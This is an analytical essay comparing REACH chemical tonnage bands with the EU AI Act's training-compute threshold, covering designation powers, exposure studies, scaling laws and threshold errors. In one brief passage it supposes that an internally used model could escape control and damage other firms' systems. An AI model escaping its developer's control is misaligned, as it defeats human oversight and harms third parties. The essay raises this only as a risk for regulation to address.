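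A restriction bans a substance or sets conditions on making, selling or using it. For example, the European Commission's review describes a ban on selling chemicals and mixtures to the public if they contain carcinogens, mutagens or reproductive toxicants above certain concentrations. The ban covers substances in categories 1A and 1B, which have the strongest evidence of these hazards, regardless of how much of them a firm makes. It does not cover finished articles such as furniture, although other product laws may.

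Volume still affects which substances the authorities deal with first. When ECHA recommends substances for the authorisation list, it normally gives priority to those with high volumes, dispersive uses or particularly persistent properties. It may therefore take longer to recommend a rare carcinogen used in a small workshop than a common one.

By the end of 2025 the Candidate List had 253 entries, 44 of them added in the previous five years, according to ChemRadar. Over those five years, ECHA and the member states prepared 14 restriction proposals, but one proposal can cover a whole family of chemicals. The proposed restriction on PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals" in products such as non-stick pans and waterproof clothing, would cover thousands.

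The European Commission has also considered an exception to the 10-tonne threshold for chemical safety reports. It would require reports at 1 to 10 tonnes for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in category 1A or 1B. The Commission's review identified 294 such substances in the lowest band. Factories that buy these chemicals must already assess the risk to their workers, but often have only general safety information from the supplier. A full report would give them specific conditions for safe use, and one supplier's work could save many customers from repeating it. REACH still has no such exception, so a firm that makes 5 tonnes of a known carcinogen can register it without comparing exposure with a no-effect level.

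### Designating an AI model below the threshold

In the AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) allows the European Commission to classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These cover:

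- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses and other users.

Half of this list relates to size, so the Commission could designate a model partly because it narrowly missed the compute threshold. The evaluation results are more useful for catching a small but dangerous model. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, lists other factors in systemic risk that compute does not capture, including how a developer releases a model and whether users can remove its safeguards.

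Only the Commission can designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. It can also ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

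Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a much larger model. The compute is less than half the threshold, so the developer doesn't notify the Commission. After release, researchers find that the model breaks into test networks about as well as the leading models. The panel sends an alert, and the Commission examines the results and designates the model. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a model above the threshold. Six months later the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

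Designation in this case comes after release, so it cannot require precautions during training. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people will already have copies that no order can recall. Annex III of REACH applies earlier, because a firm has to apply the criteria before it registers, without waiting for officials to notice the substance.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois include no equivalent power. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is not a frontier model under those laws, regardless of its capabilities.

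### Arguing that a large model is safe

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It sends its arguments with the notification and must show that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. For example, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently could submit benchmark results showing that its model performs much worse than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status and the developer must meet all the duties that come with it.

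Under REACH, a firm can usually rely on column 2 to omit a study without asking first, if it explains why in the dossier. ECHA may check the explanation later or never look at it. The AI Act is stricter, because the Commission has to accept the developer's argument before the exception applies. That is practical when there are only a few dozen large models, but ECHA could hardly approve every omitted study for thousands of substances in advance.

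The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below the compute threshold, or accepted any such argument from a developer, by October 2026. It had gained the power to enforce these duties only about two months earlier. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, based on the number of users.

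The Commission has begun to collect the information it would need. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the 60-member scientific panel has held its first meeting. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on other firms' models. A company that builds on a model might notice a dangerous ability before the model's developer does.

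In late August 2026 the Commission also asked AI companies about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese firms, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The answers could reveal a model that deserves a closer look, though the requests do not mean that any of these companies broke the law.

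### A lower threshold for biological models

The revoked Executive Order 14110 took a simpler approach. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These models learn patterns in the order of the chemical units in DNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from text, and can then propose new sequences. Scientists use them to design medicines and enzymes, but someone might also use one to design a more harmful toxin or virus.

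These models are usually much smaller than leading language models. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Without the exception, its training compute would have been too low to bring it under the order.

The main advantage of this rule was that developers could tell which threshold applied without testing the finished model, because they know before training whether their data consist mainly of biological sequences. The rule would also have covered many harmless models, such as one for designing laundry enzymes. But the order mainly required developers to report information, so the burden of including these models was fairly small.

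But the word "mainly" left a gap. If biological sequences made up 40% of a model's training data, the developer could argue that the general threshold applied, even if the model had learned more biology than a smaller specialised one.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions biological sequences too, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify. The Commission could therefore designate a chatbot with dangerous biological knowledge, but probably not a specialised design tool with more dangerous abilities.

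### Dangers that nobody has looked for

All these exceptions apply only when there is a sign of danger, and an untested product may not show one. This is the main weakness of the combined approach, and it is worst in the lowest tonnage band, where firms run the fewest tests.

The European Commission's 2019 data are consistent with this concern. Of the 5,744 substances that firms had registered with full data only at 1 to 10 tonnes, 85 (about 1.5%) were carcinogens, mutagens or reproductive toxicants in category 1A or 1B. Of the 3,520 that firms had also registered at higher tonnages, 209 (about 5.9%) were in these categories. Low-volume substances may be safer, or firms may have withdrawn dangerous ones that earned little money. But firms at higher tonnages also run the reproductive and repeated-dose studies that reveal some of these hazards. Without similar tests on both groups, nobody can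 tell how much of the difference is real.

Persistence is another example. Annex III requires the full set of information for a substance that is likely to persist and build up, but firms fully assess those properties only in the chemical safety assessment, which starts at 10 tonnes. As the European Commission notes in its review, firms will not have done this assessment for substances registered only in the lowest band.

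Supporters of the combined approach can reply that regulators can find signs of danger without expensive tests. In 2016 ECHA published an inventory of substances likely to be hazardous under Annex III, with 64,899 entries, according to Environmental Protection's *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (2016). Animal tests on that many substances would have been impractical, but ECHA could compile the list from existing data and computer predictions. A firm whose substance was listed could still submit the reduced set of data if it had good evidence that the warning was wrong.

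A prediction can be useful without being very accurate. In the previous section's hypothetical screening test, a chemical has a 5% chance of damaging fertility before screening, about 30% if it is flagged and 1.2% if it is cleared. A regulator could reasonably demand a full study of the flagged chemicals and leave the rest to the tonnage rules, if it accepted that the test would miss some dangerous ones.

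Computer models that predict chemical hazards are built from laboratory tests on other chemicals, so they work best on molecules similar to those already tested. They are less reliable for molecules with unusual structures, where a warning may matter most. The tonnage rules help supply the test data, and every study a firm runs at 100 or 1,000 tonnes can improve predictions for similar substances at 5 tonnes. A regulator that dropped the default tests and relied on predictions alone would gradually lose some of the evidence those predictions depend on.

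Someone also has to check the predictions. ECHA withdrew its inventory in May 2023 because the registration deadline had passed and newer data or methods might have emerged, according to Lisam's *List of Substances Not Benefitting from Reduced Information Requirements Removed* (2023). Firms can still use the reduced set of information, but they now have to assess the substance without the inventory. A firm that saves money by finding no hazard has little reason to run a second computer model if the first predicts none. But it must document its reasoning, so inspectors can at least repeat the prediction.

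Regulators have no comparable way to predict an AI model's abilities from its design. Two models with the same structure and training compute can have very different abilities if their developers used different data. Chemists can often learn something about a substance from its close relatives, and a regulator could try the same with AI models. For example, if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of one that can write working cyberattacks, a regulator has good reason to test the small model for the same ability. No current AI law has a rule for this, and a developer might not disclose which outputs it used.

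A short automated test could provide another warning. The AI Office could run one on new open models soon after release, since anyone can download them, and send worrying results to the scientific panel. For a closed model, the Office could test only the version customers see unless the developer gave it deeper access, and that version's safeguards may hide what the model can do.

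## Counting goods sold or counting computation used

Tonnage and training compute both measure size, but they stand in for different parts of risk. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, while training compute is a rough guide to capability, which is closer to hazard. A model that can find flaws in software has some capacity to do harm whether ten people use it or ten million. Capability does not match hazard exactly, because the same ability helps an engineer who wants to repair the flaw.

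Lawmakers' reasons fit this distinction. REACH's recitals justify the tonnage bands by the potential for exposure, while recital 111 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Recital 110 adds that these risks grow with a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. The Act therefore recognises both capability and reach as sources of risk, but its automatic threshold addresses only capability.

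Four invented cases show what each number leaves out.

| Product | Capacity for harm | Contact with people | Duties that size alone triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tonnes a year of a mild cleaning agent | Low | High | The heaviest |
| 3 tonnes a year of a substance that disrupts hormones | High | Low | The lightest |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sold to 300 laboratories | High | Low | The heaviest |
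| A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in an app with 40 million users | Modest | High | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary |

REACH requires too little information about a hormone disruptor sold in small quantities, and the AI Act places too few duties on the developer of a popular app whose model took little computation to train. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that a widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. A chatbot that gives slightly misleading answers about climate change has little effect in one conversation, but it might shift public opinion over millions of them.

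Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. They base the second claim on examples and the number of users, and do not measure any change in people's opinions.

### Timing

A chemical firm's volume usually grows after launch, and its duties grow too. ECHA lets a new registrant base its first dossier on the tonnage it expects for the calendar year, or for the next full year if production starts late in the year. When the firm reaches a higher band, it has three months to update the dossier if the extra data already exist. If they don't, it has three months to open talks with a laboratory about the studies due at 10 tonnes, or six months to submit testing proposals for those due at 100 or 1,000 tonnes. It can keep selling at the higher volume as long as it meets these deadlines.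 A firm that reaches 100 tonnes on 1 March without data from a 90-day study has until 1 September just to propose one.

An AI developer uses most of a model's training compute before release, so its duties start earlier and then change little. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the same list of duties whether the model has 5,000 users or 500 million. A smaller model can cross the compute threshold through further training, but not by gaining users.

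### Ten importers of 9 tonnes

REACH counts each firm's tonnage separately. If ten unrelated firms each import 9 tonnes of a substance a year, each must submit only the data required for 1 to 10 tonnes. A single firm importing 90 tonnes a year must also submit the 28-day study, the reproductive screening, the short-term fish test and a chemical safety report, even though people and rivers are exposed to the same amount in both cases.

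Joint dossiers lessen this effect, because firms that register the same substance share one main dossier, which must contain the data required for the highest tonnage band that any of them falls into. If an eleventh firm imports 12 tonnes, the shared dossier must include the studies for 10 to 100 tonnes. With only the original ten firms, those studies are not required, because none of the firms reaches 10 tonnes. If two of the ten merged, the studies would be required because the new company would import 18 tonnes, even though the total on the market would be the same.

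The AI Act applies its threshold to each model separately. Ten developers who each train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP use 9 × 10^25 between them, but none passes the threshold of 10^25. This flaw is less serious than it is in REACH, because compute is meant to measure capability rather than exposure. Ten such models are not generally as capable as one model trained with the whole amount, whereas ten lots of 9 tonnes of a chemical do add up to 90 tonnes. The main exception is the case Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, in which a company runs many small models together.

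### Yearly tonnes and cumulative compute

Tonnage starts again from zero each January. REACH originally used a three-year average for some substances already on the market. Under the older text of Article 3 on reachonline.eu, a firm that had made or imported such a substance for three consecutive years used its average tonnage over the previous three. Under ECHA's current guidance, every firm counts only the single calendar year. A firm whose output falls can move down a band, and it has no fixed deadline for reporting the change because the fall may be temporary.

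A yearly count works well for a substance that breaks down quickly but less well for one that persists. A firm that sells 9 tonnes a year stays in the lowest band, but after 20 years it has sold 180 tonnes, much of which could still be in soil and water.

A model's training compute is a running total that never falls. Counting it this way makes sense because a model keeps most of what it learned in earlier years. If the AI Act counted compute by calendar year, a developer could spread a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over four years and stay below the 10^25 threshold in each.

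### Users and revenue in AI law

AI law already contains two market-based measures. One is in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating models below the compute threshold. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex gives no figure for them.

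This presumption is weaker than the one for compute. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, but a model that passes 10,000 business users has met one criterion, and its developer has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model. The wording also refers to availability instead of use. If a cloud company offers a model to 12,000 registered European businesses and only 300 ever try it, the model arguably still meets the criterion. The app with 40 million consumers would not meet it if it had no business customers.

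The other measure is the $500 million revenue test that California, New York and Illinois add to their compute threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to how widely a model is used, and California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including non-AI revenue. A car maker that trained a frontier model for its own factories could face the heavier duties with no outside users, while a start-up with 50 million free users and $100 million in revenue would not.

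Measures of company size can miss small developers with influential models, and Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example. The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford the duties.

Röttger and colleagues propose a more direct count of use. Every month, each company that hosts a model would report how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. Officials would add up each model's figures across all its hosts. If ten companies each served the same open model to 900,000 people, the model would have about 9 million users, minus anyone counted by more than one host. REACH, by contrast, would treat the ten companies separately.

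Under the proposal, a model's reach would become relevant to systemic risk at perhaps millions of users, while hosts would start reporting at far fewer, probably thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting requirement to cover hundreds of companies. They reject public figures such as downloads because these don't show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

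A count of users would still miss some exposure. Röttger and colleagues include only people who interact with a model directly, because almost everyone online sees some AI-generated content. A recruiter who uses a model to sort 20,000 job applications therefore counts as one user, although the model affects all the applicants. The count would also miss people who run an open model on their own computers.

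### Counting inference

A regulator could also count inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. In the September preprint *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's threshold with the revoked Executive Order 14110 and a voluntary British code, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. The three state laws, which the comparison leaves out, also count only training. Inference compute does not trigger the EU's duties, but once a model is over the threshold, some of those duties concern its use, such as reporting serious incidents.

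The total inference compute a model uses across all its answers is related to how much it is used, and is the closest thing in AI to tonnage. The compute used per answer is related to capability, as with OpenAI's o1.

Ansari is mostly concerned with capability. An ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures illustrate the argument and do not come from an experiment. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that combines the two kinds of compute by adding their logarithms, each with a weight:

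score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Suppose the weights a and b are both 1, the logarithms are base 10, and the regulator counts inference per answer. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 10^14 per answer scores 39, as does one trained with 10^24 that uses 10^15 per answer. The second model would fall below the EU's current threshold. The paper calls the formula imperfect, and a regulator would have to justify the weights, since they determine how much extra reasoning makes up for less training.

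Llama 3.1 405B illustrates how total inference compute would grow. Running the model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so inference would match training compute after about 47 trillion tokens, three times the number in its training data. If each user had the model process 5,000 tokens a day, 100 million users would reach that total in about three months, while one million would take more than 25 years.

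Total inference compute is still a crude measure of exposure. A model that generates 20,000 reasoning tokens before it answers uses about forty times as much compute as one that generates 500, even when the same person asks the same question.

Someone would also have to measure the computation used. Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. That finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a government determined to evade them. Ansari made these ratings alone, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

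Inference is also harder to track than training. A cloud company may have a few customers who book thousands of chips for months to train models, but it handles huge numbers of small inference requests, and monitoring each one could intrude on users' privacy. Software can currently tell training and inference apart by how they use the chips, though Ansari warned in an earlier survey of chip monitoring that the two may become harder to separate. Some training already involves a lot of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a 32-billion-parameter model whose training used about four times as much compute for inference as for the rest of the training.

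### Should duties grow with use?

The argument for duties that grow with use is that harm grows with use too. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. With 10,000 medical conversations a month, this happens about once every ten months. With 500 million, it happens about 5,000 times a month. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the problem calls for a large study only at the higher volume.

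A law modelled on REACH might require a record of a model's known faults at 10,000 users, tests for bias and bad advice at 1 million, and an independent study of its effects on people at 50 million. Each step would add to the earlier ones. The developer of an unpopular model would never have to pay for the larger studies, and those studies could use evidence from real users, which does not exist before release.

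These duties would have to differ from those that now apply above 10^25 FLOP. Röttger and colleagues found that some duties in a draft of the EU's code of practice, such as adversarial testing and protecting a model's parameters, mainly address dangerous capabilities. Others, such as the report on each model, could also cover bias. If the EU simply moved popular but weaker models into its systemic-risk class, their developers would have to spend money on security that did little about misleading answers.

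The main argument against relying on use is that a model can do serious harm before anyone buys it. A thief could steal it during training. A model that its developer uses only internally, for example to write code or run experiments, could escape control and damage other firms' systems, yet its customer count would be zero. Ansari cites research concluding that the AI Act covers most internal use, but notes that nobody has worked out in detail how such duties would apply to inference.

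REACH partly avoids this problem because it counts what a firm makes, including what it doesn't sell. An AI law could similarly count internal use. Total inference would be a more useful measure than the number of users, since a dozen employees might run thousands of copies of a model day and night. But even a complete count would not help much with the most dangerous abilities. If a model can help design a biological weapon, one user may be enough to cause serious harm, so a rule that applies only after a model has a million users would take effect far too late.

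Software can also spread much faster than chemicals. A firm that wants to go from 9 tonnes to 900 usually has to build or hire production capacity, which gives it time to arrange studies. A chatbot could go from 100,000 users to 50 million within REACH's six-month deadline for testing proposals. An AI law would need shorter deadlines or duties based on the number of users a developer expects, just as ECHA uses expected tonnage for a firm's first registration.

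The problem of the ten importers could also recur. Developers replace their models often, and the AI Act regulates individual models rather than products such as ChatGPT. If a law set a threshold at 10 million users and a developer split 40 million users evenly among five versions, each version would have 8 million and fall below the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the users of closely related versions together.

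These objections count against replacing the compute threshold with a measure of use, but not against adding a measure of use alongside it. Duties to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft could still depend on training compute, because they have to start before release. Under the added measure, the developer of the app with 40 million users would have to test for bias and bad advice, even though its model was trained with less than a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold.

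## How well tonnage and compute predict risk

A tonnage threshold is useful only if tonnage predicts exposure, and a compute threshold only if training compute predicts capability. Even if it does, two equally capable models can do very different amounts of damage.

### Production volume and measured exposure

The most direct evidence on chemicals comes from ExpoCast, a research programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its researchers predict people's exposure to thousands of chemicals and check the predictions against NHANES, a national health survey that collects urine and blood samples.

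Urine shows what leaves the body, so the researchers work backwards to what went in. Wambaugh (2014), in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project*, gives the basic calculation:

daily intake per kilogram = (amount per gram of creatinine × grams of creatinine a day) ÷ body weight

Creatinine is a waste product that the body excretes at a fairly steady rate, so measuring against it corrects for how diluted a sample is. For example, if a 70-kilogram person excretes 1.5 grams of creatinine a day, and their urine contains 70 micrograms of a substance per gram of creatinine, then assuming steady intake, they take in 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Several chemicals can turn into the same substance in the body, so the researchers generated 1,500 combinations of intakes that would fit the samples.

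Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues (2013), in *High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project*, estimated intakes of 82 chemicals from urine samples. They tried to predict those intakes from production volume, a yes-or-no indicator of consumer or indoor use, and two computer models of how chemicals spread through the environment. The use indicator was the most predictive. *High Throughput Heuristics Can Forecast Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals*, a set of slides by Wambaugh (2013), gives the detailed results. The table shows how much of the variation in intakes each set of information explained. A set that explained 100% would predict every intake exactly, and one that explained 0% would do no better than guessing the average.

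| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Consumer or indoor use | 10% |
| Consumer or indoor use, plus production volume | 12% |
| Production volume combined with the first environmental model | 4% |
| Production volume combined with the second environmental model | 6% |
| The closest fit of any combination | 19% |

Adding volume to consumer use explained only two more percentage points of the variation. The version with volume did slightly worse than the one without it on a standard score that penalises extra variables. None of the versions used volume alone, so the results do not show how much volume explains by itself.

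Even weak predictions of exposure can rule out some chemicals as likely risks. Wambaugh estimated with 95% confidence that exposure to 668 of 1,936 chemicals was below 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day. Most doses that researchers had previously expected to have biological effects were higher than that. Tonnage could be useful in the same way if the substances in the lowest band had a wide enough safety margin, but a regulator would need hazard data to know whether they did.

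The researchers got better results from more detailed information on use. *High Throughput Heuristics for Prioritizing Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals*, a follow-up study from 2014, explained about half the variation across 106 chemicals with five descriptors, according to the abstract in *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014). Four of the five described use, such as whether a chemical was a pesticide or went into consumer products, and the fifth was production volume. The researchers also included two sets of random numbers among the candidate descriptors to check that the method wasn't picking up chance patterns, and the method selected neither. Production volume therefore seems to help somewhat in predicting exposure even when use is known.

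The formula could still be badly wrong about a single chemical. Triclosan, an antibacterial once common in soap and toothpaste, counted as a pesticide ingredient, and exposure to most pesticide ingredients is low. The formula put intake at about 0.0012 micrograms per kilogram a day, but other assessments had estimated 2.5 to 2.9, about 2,000 times as much.

Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*, raised the share explained to about 80%, using 114 chemicals and 13 predictors. They sorted the chemicals by whether they reach people through consumer products, food, pesticide use or industrial releases. Exposure through consumer products was associated with intakes 145 times the overall average, and exposure through food with intakes 21 times the average.

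In the full model, higher volume predicted higher intake only for pesticides. When Ring and colleagues tested one predictor at a time, volume also predicted intake for chemicals in consumer products. The predictors overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. The 80% figure probably also overstates the model's accuracy, because it measures the fit to the same chemicals the team used to build it.

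### How far the results apply to REACH

These studies cannot test REACH's lowest thresholds. US firms had to report production only if it reached 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) a year. Ring and colleagues assumed 12,500 pounds for every chemical below that amount, so a substance made at 2 tonnes and one made at 9 tonnes got the same value. Higher volumes came in broad ranges, such as 1 million to 10 million pounds (roughly 450 to 4,500 tonnes), which includes REACH's 1,000-tonne threshold. Such rough data may make volume look like a weaker predictor than it is.

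The American figures are also national production totals, whereas REACH counts each registrant's tonnage separately. If national volume predicts exposure only moderately well, one firm's share probably predicts it less well.

Another problem is that 76 of the 106 chemicals in the 2014 study were active ingredients in pesticides. REACH treats substances used only as pesticide ingredients as already registered, so its tonnage bands do not determine the data required for them. NHANES may also miss the people with the highest exposures, including workers who handle a chemical every day, and it does not measure exposure in wildlife.

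Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023) examined the European system directly in *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, but they did not measure exposure. Several of them worked for chemical companies, including Syngenta, BASF and Dow. They call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate" for human exposure, and argue that a low-volume chemical is unlikely to expose much of the population to large amounts for long. This is reasonable for the public as a whole, but workers who handle the chemical could still be exposed to a lot of it, since 5 tonnes a year divided among 500 workers is 10 kilograms each.

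According to Botham and colleagues, some substances in the low tonnage bands probably involve prolonged exposure that the limited data on them do not cover, while some in the high bands may involve hardly any human exposure. They suggest comparing the properties and uses of all registered substances with the available health data to find out how many such substances there are.

### Substances that tonnage ranks badly

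Exposure to a chemical can continue after a firm's yearly tonnage falls to zero. PFOS, a stain-repellent chemical, can spread from contaminated soil to groundwater and then drinking water for decades or even centuries after governments restrict it, according to *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* (Arp and Hale, 2022).

Ethinylestradiol, the contraceptive hormone in the Canadian lake experiment, is a clearer example of a low-volume hazard than PFOS, which industry once made in large quantities.

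Arp and Hale also show that a substance's properties can indicate exposure. They looked for substances that break down slowly and move easily through soil with water, and that are either toxic or extreme in both of those properties. Depending on the criteria, these made up 1.9% to 2.6% of all substances registered under REACH, but 24% to 30% of the registered substances detected in drinking water sources, a share about twelve times as high.

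However, at least 70% of the detected substances did not meet the criteria or lacked the data for a clear answer. Some of these, such as caffeine and benzene, reach water partly because people release such large volumes of them. Chemists also tend to test water for substances they already suspect, which could exaggerate the difference.

Some substances made in large quantities pose little risk. European firms make millions of tonnes of sucrose (ordinary sugar) a year, so tonnage alone would put it in the band with the most tests. But Annex IV of REACH exempts it from registration, along with other substances known to pose minimal risk because of their properties.

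### Training compute and capability

For AI, the best-established evidence comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and loss (prediction error). Heim and Koessler note that researchers fitted these laws to pre-training compute alone, whereas the EU's threshold also counts later training.

Later training can greatly improve a model for little extra compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that this and other enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples, usually added only about 1% to the total. A model pre-trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then improved this way might perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, yet its official total would still be less than half the EU's threshold. Because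 every major developer uses such methods, they affect the ranking only to the extent that some developers use them better than others.

The 1% figure is out of date for many reasoning models. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can take far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, as with the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier.

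Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. A threshold set between their compute levels would have covered only GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. Such exceptions matter because regulators have to classify individual models. Still, one pair of models does not disprove a broad trend, and Epoch estimated the figures because OpenAI does not publish them.

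As critics of compute thresholds argue, distillation and extra computation per answer can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a huge amount of computation per task, perhaps only people with large computing clusters could use it that way. The developer's training total would not reveal this limit.

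Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability, so a fair test of the threshold would compare models released at about the same time.

### A strong correlation can fail near the threshold

Compute can predict capability well across all models but poorly among those near the threshold. Similarly, age is a good guide to a child's height across a whole school but a poor one within a single class, where everyone is about the same age.

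A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the training compute of released models is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, and capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose also that differences in data and methods typically make a model perform as if it had about three times as much compute, or a third as much, and that these differences follow a bell curve. Compute then explains about 89% of the variation in capability across all the models, but only 25% among those between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

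If one of these models was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and another with 2 × 10^25, only the second is above the EU's threshold, but there is about a one in five chance that the first is more capable. If the first had used only 10^22 FLOP, that chance would be almost zero. Compute reliably separates small models from the largest ones, but regulators can usually tell those apart without it.

One of the chemical studies shows that a model can fit well overall but poorly for a particular group of chemicals. Ring and colleagues' model explained about 80% of the variation across 114 chemicals, whose intakes ranged over roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Among six persistent pollutants with very low intakes, it explained only 3%. The researchers suspect that their assumptions about how much of these pollutants enters the environment were wrong. Six chemicals are too few for a firm conclusion, but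 a regulator interested in persistent pollutants could not rely on the 80% figure.

### From capability to harm

A model's risk depends partly on who can use it, so even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to predict that risk. Suppose two models are equally good at finding flaws in software. If one developer gives access only to security teams it has checked and the other publishes its model's parameters, criminals could use the second model far more easily.

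Training compute does little to limit who can run a model after it is published. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. He also argues that a model can be dangerous because it helps people build a more harmful one or because someone could modify it to do harm. A test of the original model might miss both dangers.

Harm can also begin inside the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from a combination of digital systems, hardware and the way a company is run, so testing a model in isolation is not enough.

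Different kinds of study answer different parts of the question:

- A comparison of many models can show whether more compute usually means more capability.
- A test for dangerous abilities can show what one model does with particular tools and a particular amount of effort. If the model fails, it might still succeed with better tools.
- A trial can show whether people complete a harmful task more often with the model's help, usually on a harmless substitute for the real thing.
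- Incident records cover actual harm, but only after it has happened and somebody has noticed and reported it.

None of these alone shows that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about the risk at different levels of compute.

### Missed models and unnecessary tests

A dangerous product that falls below a threshold is a false negative, and a harmless one that falls above it is a false positive. The table shows both kinds of error for 200 hypothetical AI models, 10 of them dangerous.

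| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

With 2 false negatives and 12 false positives, the threshold sorts 186 of the 200 models correctly, or 93%. A regulator who assumed that every model was safe would be right about 190 of them, or 95%, but would miss all 10 dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a threshold. It is more useful to know that this one catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models, and that 12 of the 20 developers above it do tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

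Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold so that it covers 50 models, 9 of them dangerous. Developers now evaluate 30 more models, and the regulator finds one additional dangerous model. The extra evaluations might be worthwhile if that model could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if the worst it could do was write convincing spam.

How serious a false negative is also depends on what the threshold triggers. Barnett says an international ban on training above a set amount of compute would work only if models below the limit were not dangerous, since developers could train those legally. The EU's threshold mainly triggers evaluation and risk reduction, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model later. Under REACH, a substance just short of 10 tonnes still gets the basic tests, so the regulator has some data even if the risk is higher than the tonnage would predict.

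### Testing both sides of a threshold

A regulator would have trouble filling in the bottom row of that table. The law requires evaluations mainly above the threshold, so dangerous models below it could go unnoticed. The regulator might learn that 8 of the 20 large models were dangerous, miss the 2 dangerous models below the threshold, and conclude that the threshold had caught every dangerous model. REACH has the same problem with substances below 10 tonnes that damage fertility.

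The best evidence would come from independent tests of models on both sides of the compute threshold. Evaluators could take a random sample of general-purpose models trained with between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP and released in the same year. They would give every model the same tests, tools and working time, with safeguards switched off where possible. Scorers should not know each model's training compute.

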